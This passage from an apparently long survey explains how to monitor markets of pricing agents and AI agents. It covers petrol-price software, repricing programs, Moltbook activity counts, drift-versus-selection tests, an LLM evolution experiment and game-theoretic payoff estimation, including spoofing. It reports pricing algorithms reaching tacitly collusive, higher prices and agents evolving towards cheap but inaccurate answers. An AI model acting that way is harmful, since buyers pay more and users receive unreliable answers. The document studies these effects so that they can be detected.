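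Two breaks close together are weaker evidence than they may seem. Every series has a week with the highest F-statistic, even if nothing important happened that week. If those weeks fell at random over three years for the four markers, two of them would land within four weeks of each other at about 27% of stations. Requiring each break to reach a minimum size would lower that rate. The dates are more convincing, since most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software. The researchers had no list of actual adopters to check their labels against.

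Assad and colleagues also had to allow for the possibility that better-run stations both adopt the software and earn more, so they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that head offices helped stations pay for the software. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they found that margins rose only if all of the stations adopted.

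Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where nobody adopted. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30% in its announcement of a talk by Ershov. A working version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used three markers, replacing the oil and weather responses with the average size of price changes. It classed about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average margin increase of 9%. All these estimates show an increase, but its size seems to depend on how the researchers identify adopters.

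In the working version, margins in markets with two stations did not start to rise until about a year after both had adopted. Stations in these markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, which makes undercutting less profitable. The delay might have given a monitor tracking adoption months of notice before drivers paid more. However, the researchers located the breaks in hindsight, with data from both sides of each date. An observer in mid-2017 would have had to wait for enough weeks of later data to tell a lasting change from a brief one.

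The researchers take the delay as a sign that the programs learned to avoid competition. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that pricing algorithms in an influential simulation by Calvano and colleagues needed about a million steps to settle on a strategy. Petrol prices changed about once an hour, so a million steps would take 114 years. Commercial programs may need much less time, because they first train on historical prices and sales and newer learning methods are faster than the one in the simulation, but the delay still doesn't prove that the programs learned.

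### Repricing programs in online shops

Adopting pricing software can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses online retail data to follow sellers who started using repricing programs, which automatically adjust a seller's price when rivals change theirs. These sellers cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Many programs undercut the cheapest rival, and two such programs will quickly drive each other's prices down to cost.

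Software companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage rivals to follow. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. A monitor that counted sellers with repricing software would have grouped undercutting and resetting programs together, although they had opposite effects on buyers. The price cycles that resetting produces were still rare in the data, but according to the paper's model, cycling and prices could both rise significantly if the available programs stayed the same.

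The company that sells the software can also change the mix. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked people to build pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Two rules then competed for 50 periods, with the cheaper seller winning each sale. Different versions of the dashboard warned about price wars, offered advice from a language model, or offered ready-made rules. Most of these changes raised prices, and the average price was highest when the dashboard supplied a tit-for-tat rule. Advice from a language model did not raise prices further.

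Participants chose more cooperative rules even though the game and its payoffs were the same in every version. Simple if-then rules like these are still far more common in online retail than programs that learn. A redesign of one popular dashboard could therefore look like many sellers separately discovering that cooperation is profitable, if judged from price data. Replacing the sellers could have a similar effect. When Hillenbrand and colleagues gave the same task to language models, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often chose tit-for-tat and reached higher prices than people did. Non-reasoning models chose undercutting more often, and their prices were low.

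### Counting agents on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion forum on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Its records are public and cover far more agents than any experiment. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the forum's first eight months. The size of the population depends heavily on which agents one counts.

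| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents | about 1,500,000 |
| Agents that posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October | 184,909 |
| Agents active in the busiest week | about 124,000 |
| People operating the registered agents | about 17,000 |

Activity peaked during the launch, and the number of agents active each week then fell by more than a factor of ten. By October, only a few tens of new agents became active each day. Such a steep fall can change the mix of strategies even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose 124,000 agents are split equally between strategies A and B, and 95% of the A agents leave but only 85% of the B agents do. The population shrinks to 12,400, and A's share falls from 50% to 25%.

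Short bursts from a few sources can also dominate the data. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 96% of all posts on 9 February were machine-readable commands for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. These commands made up 57% of posts in the platform's first month. Their fixed format makes them easy to remove, but a monitor would have to know about the scheme. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced 32% of all comments in a two-week period to four accounts. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

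It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting alone. People could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw allowed outsiders to post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to try to separate human influence from autonomous activity. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours give one well above 1.

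Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the sample had the five posts that Li required. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous (values below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (values above 1). The remaining 29.9% were ambiguous.

A 44-hour shutdown gave Li a way to check the method, because owners had to log their agents in again by hand when the platform restarted. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall, but the gap is smaller, though still large, when compared with the 54.8% in the main classification. An early return shows only that an owner was paying attention, not that the owner dictated the posts. An agent that posts in response to news would also look irregular, while a person could order promotional posts on a fixed schedule. Li searched for promotional and similar language and found no association with timing.

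The estimated autonomous share ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% over the two weeks, and three quarters of the agents first classed as autonomous later disappeared from the data. A monitor could easily have mistaken this turnover for a change in how agents behave.

### Possible causes of a shift

Suppose Hold's share in the invented marketplace rises from 50% to 60% over two months. This rise could have at least five causes.

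| Cause | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Sellers switched because Hold earned more | Switching is more common where Hold's lead in payoff is larger |
| Random drift | More sellers than usual happened to copy a Hold user | Similar markets move in different directions |
| Biased copying | Sellers copied a popular seller, whatever it earned | Switching follows popularity even where Hold earns less |
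| Entry and exit | Undercut users left, or new sellers arrived with Hold | Sellers present throughout kept their programs |
| Outside shock | A vendor changed a default setting or updated a model | Many sellers changed on the same day |

What happens next depends on the cause of the shift. If Hold's share is above the 50% threshold, selection would keep moving the market towards all-Hold. Drift could move the share in either direction, and a new default stops changing it once it has reached everyone who accepts defaults. These causes can also combine, as when a new default pushes Hold's share above the threshold and selection then moves it higher.

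Random drift tends to be smaller when more decision-makers act independently. If each of N sellers copies a randomly chosen seller every week, and Hold's share is x, the weekly change in x has a standard deviation of √(x(1 − x)/N). At a share of 50%, that is 11 percentage points for 20 sellers but only 1.6 points for 1,000. For Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts, it would be 0.04 points if every account decided independently, and about 0.4 points if their 17,000 operators made the decisions. Drift could therefore plausibly explain a large shift in a small local market, but not one across a big platform.

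Researchers disagree about how much Moltbook's agents influence one another. Feng and colleagues found that agents, especially popular ones, tended to publish more than half of their posts after their top-voted post, and concluded that agents respond strongly to rewards. The launch may explain some of this pattern. If votes were most plentiful in the first weeks, an agent's top-voted post would tend to come early, and most of its other posts would come later even if the agent ignored votes.

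Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, concluded that agents ignore feedback and do not adapt to those they interact with. They counted a change in an agent as adaptation only if it went beyond the agent's own drift and outside variation. They also found that the average content of posts soon became stable, while individual posts remained diverse and the vocabulary kept changing. So a steady average can hide a lot of change, and a shift among such agents need not have spread by copying.

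### A test of selection against drift

Population geneticists face a similar problem when a gene variant becomes more common. The frequency increment test, which Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin introduced in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013), uses only the variant's share at successive times. Drift produces larger changes when a share is near 50% and when more time passes between observations, so the test first rescales each change. If x(i) is the share at time t(i), the rescaled increment is

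Y(i) = (x(i) − x(i−1)) / √( x(i−1) × (1 − x(i−1)) × (t(i) − t(i−1)) ).

Under drift alone, the increments are independent and roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/N. N is usually unknown, so the test estimates the variance from the data. With L increments whose mean is Ȳ and whose sample variance is S², the test statistic is

t = Ȳ / √(S²/L).

An observer compares the test statistic with Student's t-distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom. The approximation works as long as the shares stay well away from 0 and 1.

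In the following example, Hold's share rises from 50% to 63% in five weeks in both of two markets.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold's share in market A | 50% | 53% | 54% | 58% | 60% | 63% |
| Rescaled increment in A | | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| Hold's share in market B | 50% | 58% | 52% | 61% | 55% | 63% |
| Rescaled increment in B | | 0.160 | −0.122 | 0.180 | −0.123 | 0.161 |

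The mean increment is about 0.05 in both markets. In market A, the increments have a standard deviation of 0.023, so t = 5.1. Drift alone would produce a t at least this far from zero only about 0.7% of the time. In market B, the standard deviation is 0.159, so t = 0.72, and drift alone would produce a t at least that far from zero about half the time.

The result for market B does not show that drift caused the rise. A standard deviation of 0.159 is what drift would produce among about 40 independent sellers. If the market has 2,000, its weekly swings are about seven times too large for drift, and something else must be causing them, such as sampling error or a series of promotions. The standard test leaves out this check, which requires a rough estimate of how many sellers decide independently.

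A high value of t does not prove that payoffs caused the shift either. The same pattern as in market A would appear if sellers steadily copied a popular rival, or if new customers kept arriving and accepting a default. The test separates a consistent push from undirected drift, but an observer needs other evidence to identify what caused the push.

The test can also miss sudden changes. Suppose a model update cuts Hold's share from 57% to 44% in one week, and the share is constant before and after. Only one increment differs from zero, so t is exactly −1 however large the fall. With five increments, significance at the 5% level requires a t of −2.8. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018), which examines the test's use on historical texts, reports that it also has little power when selection is very weak or so strong that one variant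 takes over within a few observations. A structural-break test of the kind used on petrol prices suits sudden changes better.

### Evolution in a simulated market

In an experiment, researchers can turn selection off and see which shifts remain. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, did this with populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer it submitted.

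In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. Agents that went bankrupt left the population. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not adapt deliberately.

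The third, neutral condition had no payments. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts took their places. The researchers ran each condition ten times for 25 rounds. The table gives the averages.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fines errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
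| Market that charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection was severe in both markets. The average agent in the first market was 37% accurate but needed 80% accuracy to break even, and it lost 215 units a round. In the second market, the average agent lost 209 units a round at the start, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds, and was still losing 60 a round at the end.

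Accuracy rose by 29 points even in the neutral condition, where nothing rewarded it, probably because the model tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them. The rise was statistically significant before correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.039) but not after (p = 0.117), so Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias in the rewriting. If the rise is real and simply adds to the effect of selection, selection accounts for only about 27 of the 57 points that agents gained in the market that fined errors. On the same assumption, selection lowered accuracy by about 57 points in the market that charged for tokens, twice the observed fall, because it also had to offset the upward drift.

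An observer who compared only the first and last rounds would have overestimated selection in one market and underestimated it in the other. Vallinder and Hughes's experiment has the same problem. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o, but as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, the experiment had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from how each model rewrote inherited strategies.

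The fall to 10% accuracy is the most important result for a monitor. The market charged only for tokens, with no penalty for wrong answers. But agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and were more often right, and the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the model and not from the market. Prompts that survived the token charge included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

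Real users also pay for tokens, and many cannot easily check the answers they get. If they keep the cheapest agents that seem to work, they could unintentionally lower accuracy. A marketplace that rewards sellers' agents for speed might end up with agents that check fewer facts before they quote a price. Monitoring only the traits that a market rewards would miss such changes, so it would help to test in advance which other traits vary with the rewarded ones in the models that agents use.

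The ancestry of the prompts also gave evidence of selection. Of the 20 original lines of descent, an average of 1.3 survived to the final round in the market that charged for tokens, 5.1 in the market that fined errors, and 6.7 in the neutral condition. In the neutral condition, chance alone eliminated about two thirds of the lines. The loss of many lines is therefore weak evidence of selection unless an observer knows how many would have disappeared anyway.

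The experiment shows that market rules can select for behaviour that nobody rewards, but it used only one model and one type of task, and the agents did not trade or communicate. Because an agent's earnings did not depend on what the others did, there was no tipping point like the one between Hold and Undercut.

### A neutral baseline outside the laboratory

A monitor can approximate a live market in which payoffs don't matter by simulating it. The simulation estimates how far copying errors and chance would move the mix of strategies without selection. It requires records of which agent configurations descend from which, how often users replace them, and how many users decide independently. The monitor copies the current configurations into a test environment, has the same models rewrite them, and replaces agents at random at the rate seen in the market. Users' own edits are harder to reproduce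 because users usually rewrite prompts to earn more.

Monitoring also requires data from more than one market. Agents within a run become related to one another, so Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as a single observation, and ten runs were too few to settle whether the 29-point rise in the neutral condition was real. Similarly, a platform with a million agents in one connected market provides only one observation. The petrol study had an advantage because Germany has many separate local markets. Stations that used the software but had no nearby competitor also served as a partial baseline. Their margins did not rise, which suggests that the effect required competition between stations.

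Dated records of model updates, new defaults and outages would help separate shocks from gradual change. A platform operator could also introduce a new default for a random half of its sellers. Comparing the two halves would show how much of a shift the default caused, provided the two groups rarely interacted.

Shuffling the data is an easier way to get a baseline. Feng and colleagues tested whether Moltbook agents wrote about the interests in their profiles. They first compared posts with the profiles of randomly chosen agents and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. When they compared posts with their own authors' profiles, 5.8% exceeded it, hardly more than chance. A market monitor could shuffle profits among sellers and check whether the real profits predict the spread of strategies better than the shuffled profits do. This would help distinguish selection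 from the copying of popular sellers, but it requires data on what each strategy earns, which sellers rarely publish.

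## Estimating payoffs: empirical game-theoretic analysis

Even if sellers published all their profits, the figures would cover only the combinations of strategies that sellers have already used. Researchers estimate the missing payoffs by running strategies against one another in a simulator. This method, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, dates from around 2000, when researchers began applying it to auctions and online pricing too complicated to solve with formulas.

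### From strategies to a payoff table

The analysis runs in a loop:

1. Choose a few strategies, such as the pricing programs that sellers use now.
2. Simulate each combination of strategies many times, or collect records of it.
3. Average each strategy's payoffs in each combination and enter them in a table.
4. Solve the table for mixes in which no agent gains by switching to another strategy in the table.
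5. Look for a strategy outside the table that would earn more against such a mix.
6. If there is one, add it, simulate the new combinations, and return to step 3.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the early steps with a small auction game. Three bidders compete for three goods, which are sold one after another to the highest bidder at the price bid. The three strategies are to always offer 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next good would add to the value of the bidder's collection. The researchers simulated each combination of strategies 10,000 times. Offering 70% always earned less than offering 50%, so the solution depends only on the four combinations in which no one offers 70%.

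| Bidders offering 30% | Bidders offering 50% | Payoff to each 30% bidder | Payoff to each 50% bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 51.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 36.8 |

If all three offer 30%, a bidder who switches to 50% reduces its payoff from 51.5 to 44.2, so this is an equilibrium. If all three offer 50%, a bidder who switches to 30% gains 0.1. Without that gain, the table would have a second equilibrium. If payoffs varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20, each average over 10,000 runs would have a standard error of 0.2, too large to tell whether the gain is real.

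In this case the uncertainty hardly affects where a population would end up. If the true difference were 0.1 in the other direction, a large population of 50% bidders would be stable, but only until about 1.3% of them switched to 30%, after which the rest would gain by switching too. Knowing the size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction is therefore more useful than knowing only that the equilibrium exists.

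The number of players matters more here. In a five-bidder version of the auction, each bidder earns 37.6 if all offer 30%, and one who switches to 50% earns 39.2. Everyone offering 30% is therefore no longer an equilibrium, as it was with three bidders, although the available strategies are the same. A monitor could make a serious mistake by applying payoffs estimated in small groups to a larger market.

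### Reducing the number of combinations

Three bidders with three strategies can combine in 27 ways, but Wellman and colleagues needed to simulate only ten. The bidders are interchangeable, so a bidder's payoff depends on how many rivals use each strategy and not on which rivals they are. With n interchangeable players and k strategies, the number of distinct combinations is

(n + k − 1)! / (n! × (k − 1)!).

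For 10 players and 5 strategies, this formula gives 1,001 combinations, compared with 5^10, or about 9.8 million, if the players were not interchangeable. Buyers and sellers are not interchangeable, and neither are large and small sellers, but analysts can treat each group as a separate role and count strategies within it.

With 100 agents and 5 strategies, the table would still need 4.6 million combinations. If agents meet in pairs, as in the Hold and Undercut market, it needs only the payoffs for each pair of strategies. If all 100 agents affect one another, as they do on a shared service, analysts can approximate the game with a smaller one. In one method, deviation-preserving reduction, a single agent chooses its own strategy while the other 99 act in three blocks of 33, which leaves 175 combinations. Wellman and colleagues report that a study of financial markets with up to 216 agents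 used reductions to four or six players, and that the resulting errors were small compared with the variability of the simulations.

Such blocks could hide a tipping point, however. If a service collapses once 20 of its 100 users send too many requests, simulations with 0, 1, 33 or 34 heavy users would show that it works with 1 and fails with 33, but not where the change occurs. An analyst would have to run extra simulations between 1 and 33 to find it.

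Checking whether one state is stable takes much less work than estimating the full table. If every agent uses the same strategy, an analyst needs payoffs only for that combination and for each one in which a single agent switches to a different strategy. With five strategies, that is five combinations, however many agents there are. A monitor could therefore recheck the current state of a market often, even if estimating the full table would take too much work.

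### How many plays are enough?

Payoffs vary from one play to the next, so every entry in the table is an estimate. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent plays misses the true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). If the table has K entries, the probability that at least one misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this probability equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

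n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

For 100 entries, an error of 0.05 and a 5% risk, n is about 1,660 plays per entry. Halving the error would quadruple n, but a table with ten times as many entries would need only about 2,120 plays per entry. The total number of plays still grows quickly as the table gets larger. The game with 10 players and 5 strategies has 3,575 payoffs in its 1,001 combinations, and the same accuracy would require about 2.4 million plays. If the players were language models that each made 20 moves per play, they would make about 475 million decisions.

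The number of plays needed, n, grows with the square of the payoff range. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* examines a small poker game with payoffs from −13 to 13, where 100 plays of each combination gave virtually no guarantee of accuracy to within 0.05. Guaranteeing that accuracy with 95% confidence would have required 886,000 plays per combination.

Such guarantees are conservative because they hold for any distribution of payoffs within the range. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that Hoeffding's bound becomes impractical as games grow, and they develop alternatives. In their tests, estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted.

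An analyst can also use the bootstrap to measure uncertainty after the simulations. Wellman and colleagues give an example with two bidders, two strategies and only 20 plays of each combination. A theoretical bound guaranteed accuracy only to within about 5.6, too loose to be of much use for payoffs of that size. They then solved the estimated game, redrew 20 results at random from each set of 20, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the solution's regret. Over 50 such redraws, the regret averaged 0.24 and 95% of the values were below about 0.72, compared with a true regret of 0.01.

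Correcting payoffs for luck can reduce the number of plays needed to estimate them. In a simulated computer-parts market, each play took seven hours of processor time, and payoffs depended heavily on random consumer demand. Researchers estimated how demand affected payoffs and adjusted each result for it, which cut the simulation needed by up to half.

### Accurate equilibria and inaccurate tipping points

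Small errors in the estimated payoffs give agents at most a small incentive to leave the estimated equilibrium. Suppose every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, and no agent can gain by switching strategies in the estimated game. An agent's current strategy may earn up to ε less than estimated, and an alternative may earn up to ε more. Switching could therefore gain the agent at most 2ε, so the estimated equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game. *A Generalised Method* proves this for any number of players.

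The same paper applies the result to recorded matches between versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. For one group of three versions, the researchers had between 63 and 133 games for each pair, which was enough for only a very loose guarantee. With at least 78% probability, the estimated win rates were within 0.15 of the true rates. In that case, the best version in the table was an equilibrium with a regret of at most 0.30, meaning that switching to another version could raise the win rate by at most 30 percentage points.

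By a similar argument, every true equilibrium has a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game. A monitor that lists every mix with an estimated regret of at most 2ε will therefore not miss any true equilibrium among the strategies in its table, but the list may include false alarms with a true regret of up to 4ε.

Errors in the payoff table can still move a tipping point. In the Hold and Undercut market, suppose the true payoff to each of two Hold sellers is 6, but the monitor's table gives 5. Hold then earns 6x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 5x when its share is x, and Undercut still earns 2 + 2x. These are equal at the true threshold, x = 1/3. The estimated table has the right stable states, all-Hold and all-Undercut, but puts the threshold at 1/2. If 40% of sellers run Hold, the monitor would expect them to switch to Undercut, while the true payoffs would lead the market to all-Hold.

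The general formula shows which payoffs matter. Let a be Hold's payoff against Hold, b its payoff against Undercut, c Undercut's payoff against Hold, and d its payoff against Undercut. The threshold is

x* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

Both differences in the example, a − c and d − b, are only 1, so small errors in the payoffs can move the threshold a long way. If each of the four payoffs may be off by up to ε, the threshold can lie anywhere between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. An error of 0.25 in each payoff can move it to 25% or 75%.

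To guarantee the threshold to within five percentage points, the monitor would need payoffs accurate to 0.05. If payoffs from single encounters range from 0 to 10, Hoeffding's bound requires about 100,000 plays per entry. A less pessimistic calculation, which assumes independent errors and a standard deviation of 2 per encounter, gives about 1,600 plays for a 95% confidence interval of that width. This is feasible for a simple pricing simulator, but more plays reduce only random error. They won't correct an error in the threshold that arises because the simulator models buyers' behaviour incorrectly.

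### A market with a manipulator

One of the most developed applications to markets concerns spoofing, which is placing large orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. Fake buy orders make demand look strong, so other traders raise their prices and the spoofer can sell to them. US law has banned spoofing since 2010, but a trader's intent is hard to prove.

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated a market for a single security with two families of trading strategies. Zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book, the public list of unfilled orders. They estimate the security's value from their own noisy information and ask for a random profit margin. Belief-learning traders also use recent orders to estimate the probability that an order at each price will be filled, and choose the price with the highest expected profit.

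Suppose a belief-learning buyer values the security at 110. From recent orders, it estimates that a bid of 100 has an 80% chance of success and a bid of 103 has a 95% chance. The expected profit is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the lower bid and 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 for the higher one, so the buyer bids 100. Now a spoofer posts many buy orders at 101 that go unfilled. The buyer counts them as evidence that bids around that level fail and lowers its estimate for a bid of 100 to 50%. That bid's expected profit falls to 5, so the buyer bids 103 instead. A zero-intelligence trader would not react, because it ignores other traders' orders.

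The simulated spoofer always kept its large order one price step below the best genuine bid, so it never had to buy. Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of traders' strategies they examined, in nine market environments. They used the results to estimate a payoff table and solved it for approximate equilibria, first without the spoofer. In most environments, some or all traders used belief learning in equilibrium, which made prices more accurate and raised the market's surplus (the total gain to all traders).

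They then added the spoofer while keeping the traders' strategies fixed. Prices rose if there were enough belief learners, and surplus shifted between the two groups of traders. Finally, they estimated and solved the game again with the spoofer present, so that the traders could respond. Belief learning became less common in equilibrium but survived in most environments. Spoofing generally reduced the market's surplus, although belief learning still benefited welfare.

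The middle step alone would not have shown how traders respond to spoofing. The last step shows that they do respond, but enough of them still find it worthwhile to read the order book for spoofing to work. A monitor that sees the share of belief learners fall after a manipulator arrives should therefore not assume that this shift will stop the manipulation.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in a longer study also called *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, found the same pattern across a wider range of settings. Wellman and colleagues count 36 settings, consisting of 18 market configurations, each with and without a manipulator. The study also tested a remedy that hides the best few price levels in the order book. This makes it harder to place convincing fake orders but deprives honest traders of useful information. The researchers solved the game again under the new rule to account for changes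 in traders' strategies, and found conditions in which hiding prices improved welfare. Spoofers could probe the market to discover the hidden prices, but the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

Conditions outside the table also affect the results. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in later simulations that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in highly liquid markets, where traders can easily find someone to trade with. All these results also depend on which strategies were available. The original spoofer followed one script and could react instantly, and the other traders chose from two families of strategies. Comparing equilibria with and without a manipulator also doesn't show how quickly traders would move from one to the other.

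### Simulated and recorded play

Recorded play avoids the risk of a faulty simulator, but it may not include rare combinations of strategies. Suppose 99% of sellers in the Hold and Undercut market run Hold, and sellers meet at random. Of 10,000 recorded encounters, about 9,801 would be between two Hold sellers, 198 between a Hold and an Undercut seller, and only one between two Undercut sellers. The tipping point depends on the payoff when two Undercut sellers meet as much as on the other payoffs, so records are least useful for estimating it when the market is furthest from it.

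*A Generalised Method* gives an example of how rare strong strategies can be. People on Facebook played Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides 100 troops among five battlefields and wins those where they have more troops than their opponent. The most common division, 34, 33, 33, 0 and 0, appeared 271 times. The division 36, 35, 24, 3 and 2 had the highest win rate, 74%, but appeared only once. Another division, 37, 37, 21, 3 and 2, had a win rate of 73% and appeared 17 times.

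The rules of Colonel Blotto fix the payoffs, so the researchers could calculate that if these two strong divisions met, the one with the lower win rate on Facebook would win 67% of the time. Success against the present population is therefore a poor guide to which of two strategies would win as both became common. In a market without exact payoff rules, an analyst would have to simulate these encounters or wait for them to occur.

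Recorded payoffs also mix the effect of a strategy with the qualities of those who choose it. For example, if sellers with low costs tend to choose Undercut, its recorded profits will be higher than other sellers could expect from switching to it. The same problem arose with better-run stations in the petrol study. An analyst can separate the two effects in a simulator by giving the same seller each program in turn. A platform could approximate this by assigning programs at random to sellers who agree to take part.

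When a combination has been neither simulated nor recorded, analysts can predict its payoff from similar ones. Wellman and colleagues tried this for the auction game by adding a bidder who offers 40%. With both rivals offering 30%, averaging the neighbouring payoffs gave a prediction of 47.9, while simulation gave 50.5. This error of 2.6 is much larger than some of the differences that determine the game's equilibria, so it would be safer to use predictions to choose which combinations to simulate next.

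Recorded and simulated payoffs work best together, because a monitor can simulate common combinations as well as rare ones and compare the results with the recorded payoffs. If the two disagree on common combinations, the simulator's estimates for rare ones deserve little trust. Agreement makes those estimates more credible, but they could still be wrong, since sellers may behave differently in a price war than in ordinary trading.

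### Strategies missing from the table

Even a perfectly accurate table can mislead if it leaves out an important strategy. An equilibrium of the table only guarantees that nobody gains by switching to another strategy in the table. Wellman and colleagues show with a small example how far such an equilibrium can be from a true one. Each entry is the payoff to the player using the strategy on the left.

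| | Rival uses 1 | Rival uses 2 | Rival uses 3 | Rival uses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strategy 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

An analyst who knows only strategy 1 concludes that both players will use it. The regret is 3, because a player could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. When the analyst adds strategy 2, the solution is for both players to use that, but the gain from switching to strategy 4 is now 4. Adding strategy 3 raises the regret to 5, and it falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4. The analyst could not have seen from the table that adding strategies 2 and 3 made the conclusion worse.

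Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) automate the search for missing strategies. The method starts with a few strategies and solves the game among them. An "oracle", usually a neural network trained by trial and error, then searches the full range of possible strategies for a best response to that solution. The method adds this response to the payoff table, estimates the new payoffs and repeats. It can stop when new responses no longer earn noticeably more than the strategies already in the table. The final solution would then be an equilibrium of the full game if the oracle could always find the true best response, but in practice training may have missed a profitable strategy.

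The analyst also has to decide which opponents the oracle should train against. Training against the current equilibrium can produce narrowly specialized strategies that do badly against other opponents. Alternatives include training against an equal mix of all the strategies so far, only the latest strategy, or a mix from another solver such as α-Rank. No choice is best in every game, and even comparing them fairly is difficult. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, by Wang, Ma and Wellman, studies how to find a good set of strategies in as few rounds as possible. In one simple auction game, adding strategies at random was substantially faster than responding to the equilibrium each time.

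In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) also change the form of the table, so that it records the order of moves and what each player knows when it moves. They train against equilibria that require sensible choices even in situations the players do not expect to reach. In their experiments, this produced better models of the underlying games than training against ordinary Nash equilibria. Situations that are never reached matter in pricing, where a seller may keep its price high because it expects rivals to punish a cut.

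### Language models as oracles

A trained neural network may play well, but its strategy is hard to work out. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with a language model that writes its best response as a commented program. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the rules of the game and either its opponents' source code or descriptions of their strategies. In some versions, the model then revised its program based on the program's score.

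The researchers ran the method for 20 rounds on repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each match lasted 1,000 throws, so a program could look for patterns in its opponent's play. They tested the resulting mix of programs against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions.

| Method | Average score per match | Largest average loss to any one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written in one attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 |
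| Programs revised if they lost | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Programs improved by evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Neural networks (standard PSRO) | −108.9 | 423.2 |

All three versions with written programs did far better than the neural networks. Evolutionary search had the smallest worst-case loss, but its results varied so much between repetitions that its advantage over simple revision is uncertain. It also earned much less on average. The search is designed to do well against the strong strategies in the current solution and gives little weight to exploiting weak ones. That could be a drawback for a monitor, because a real population may contain many weak strategies that its users would profit from exploiting.

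In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite another part of PSRO, the part that chooses the training opponents. The resulting algorithms performed well, but they contained complicated rules that fitted the four games used to develop them. Simpler versions did better on other games. The experiments used exact payoffs and exact best responses, so they do not show how well the new procedures would work with noisy estimates from a market.

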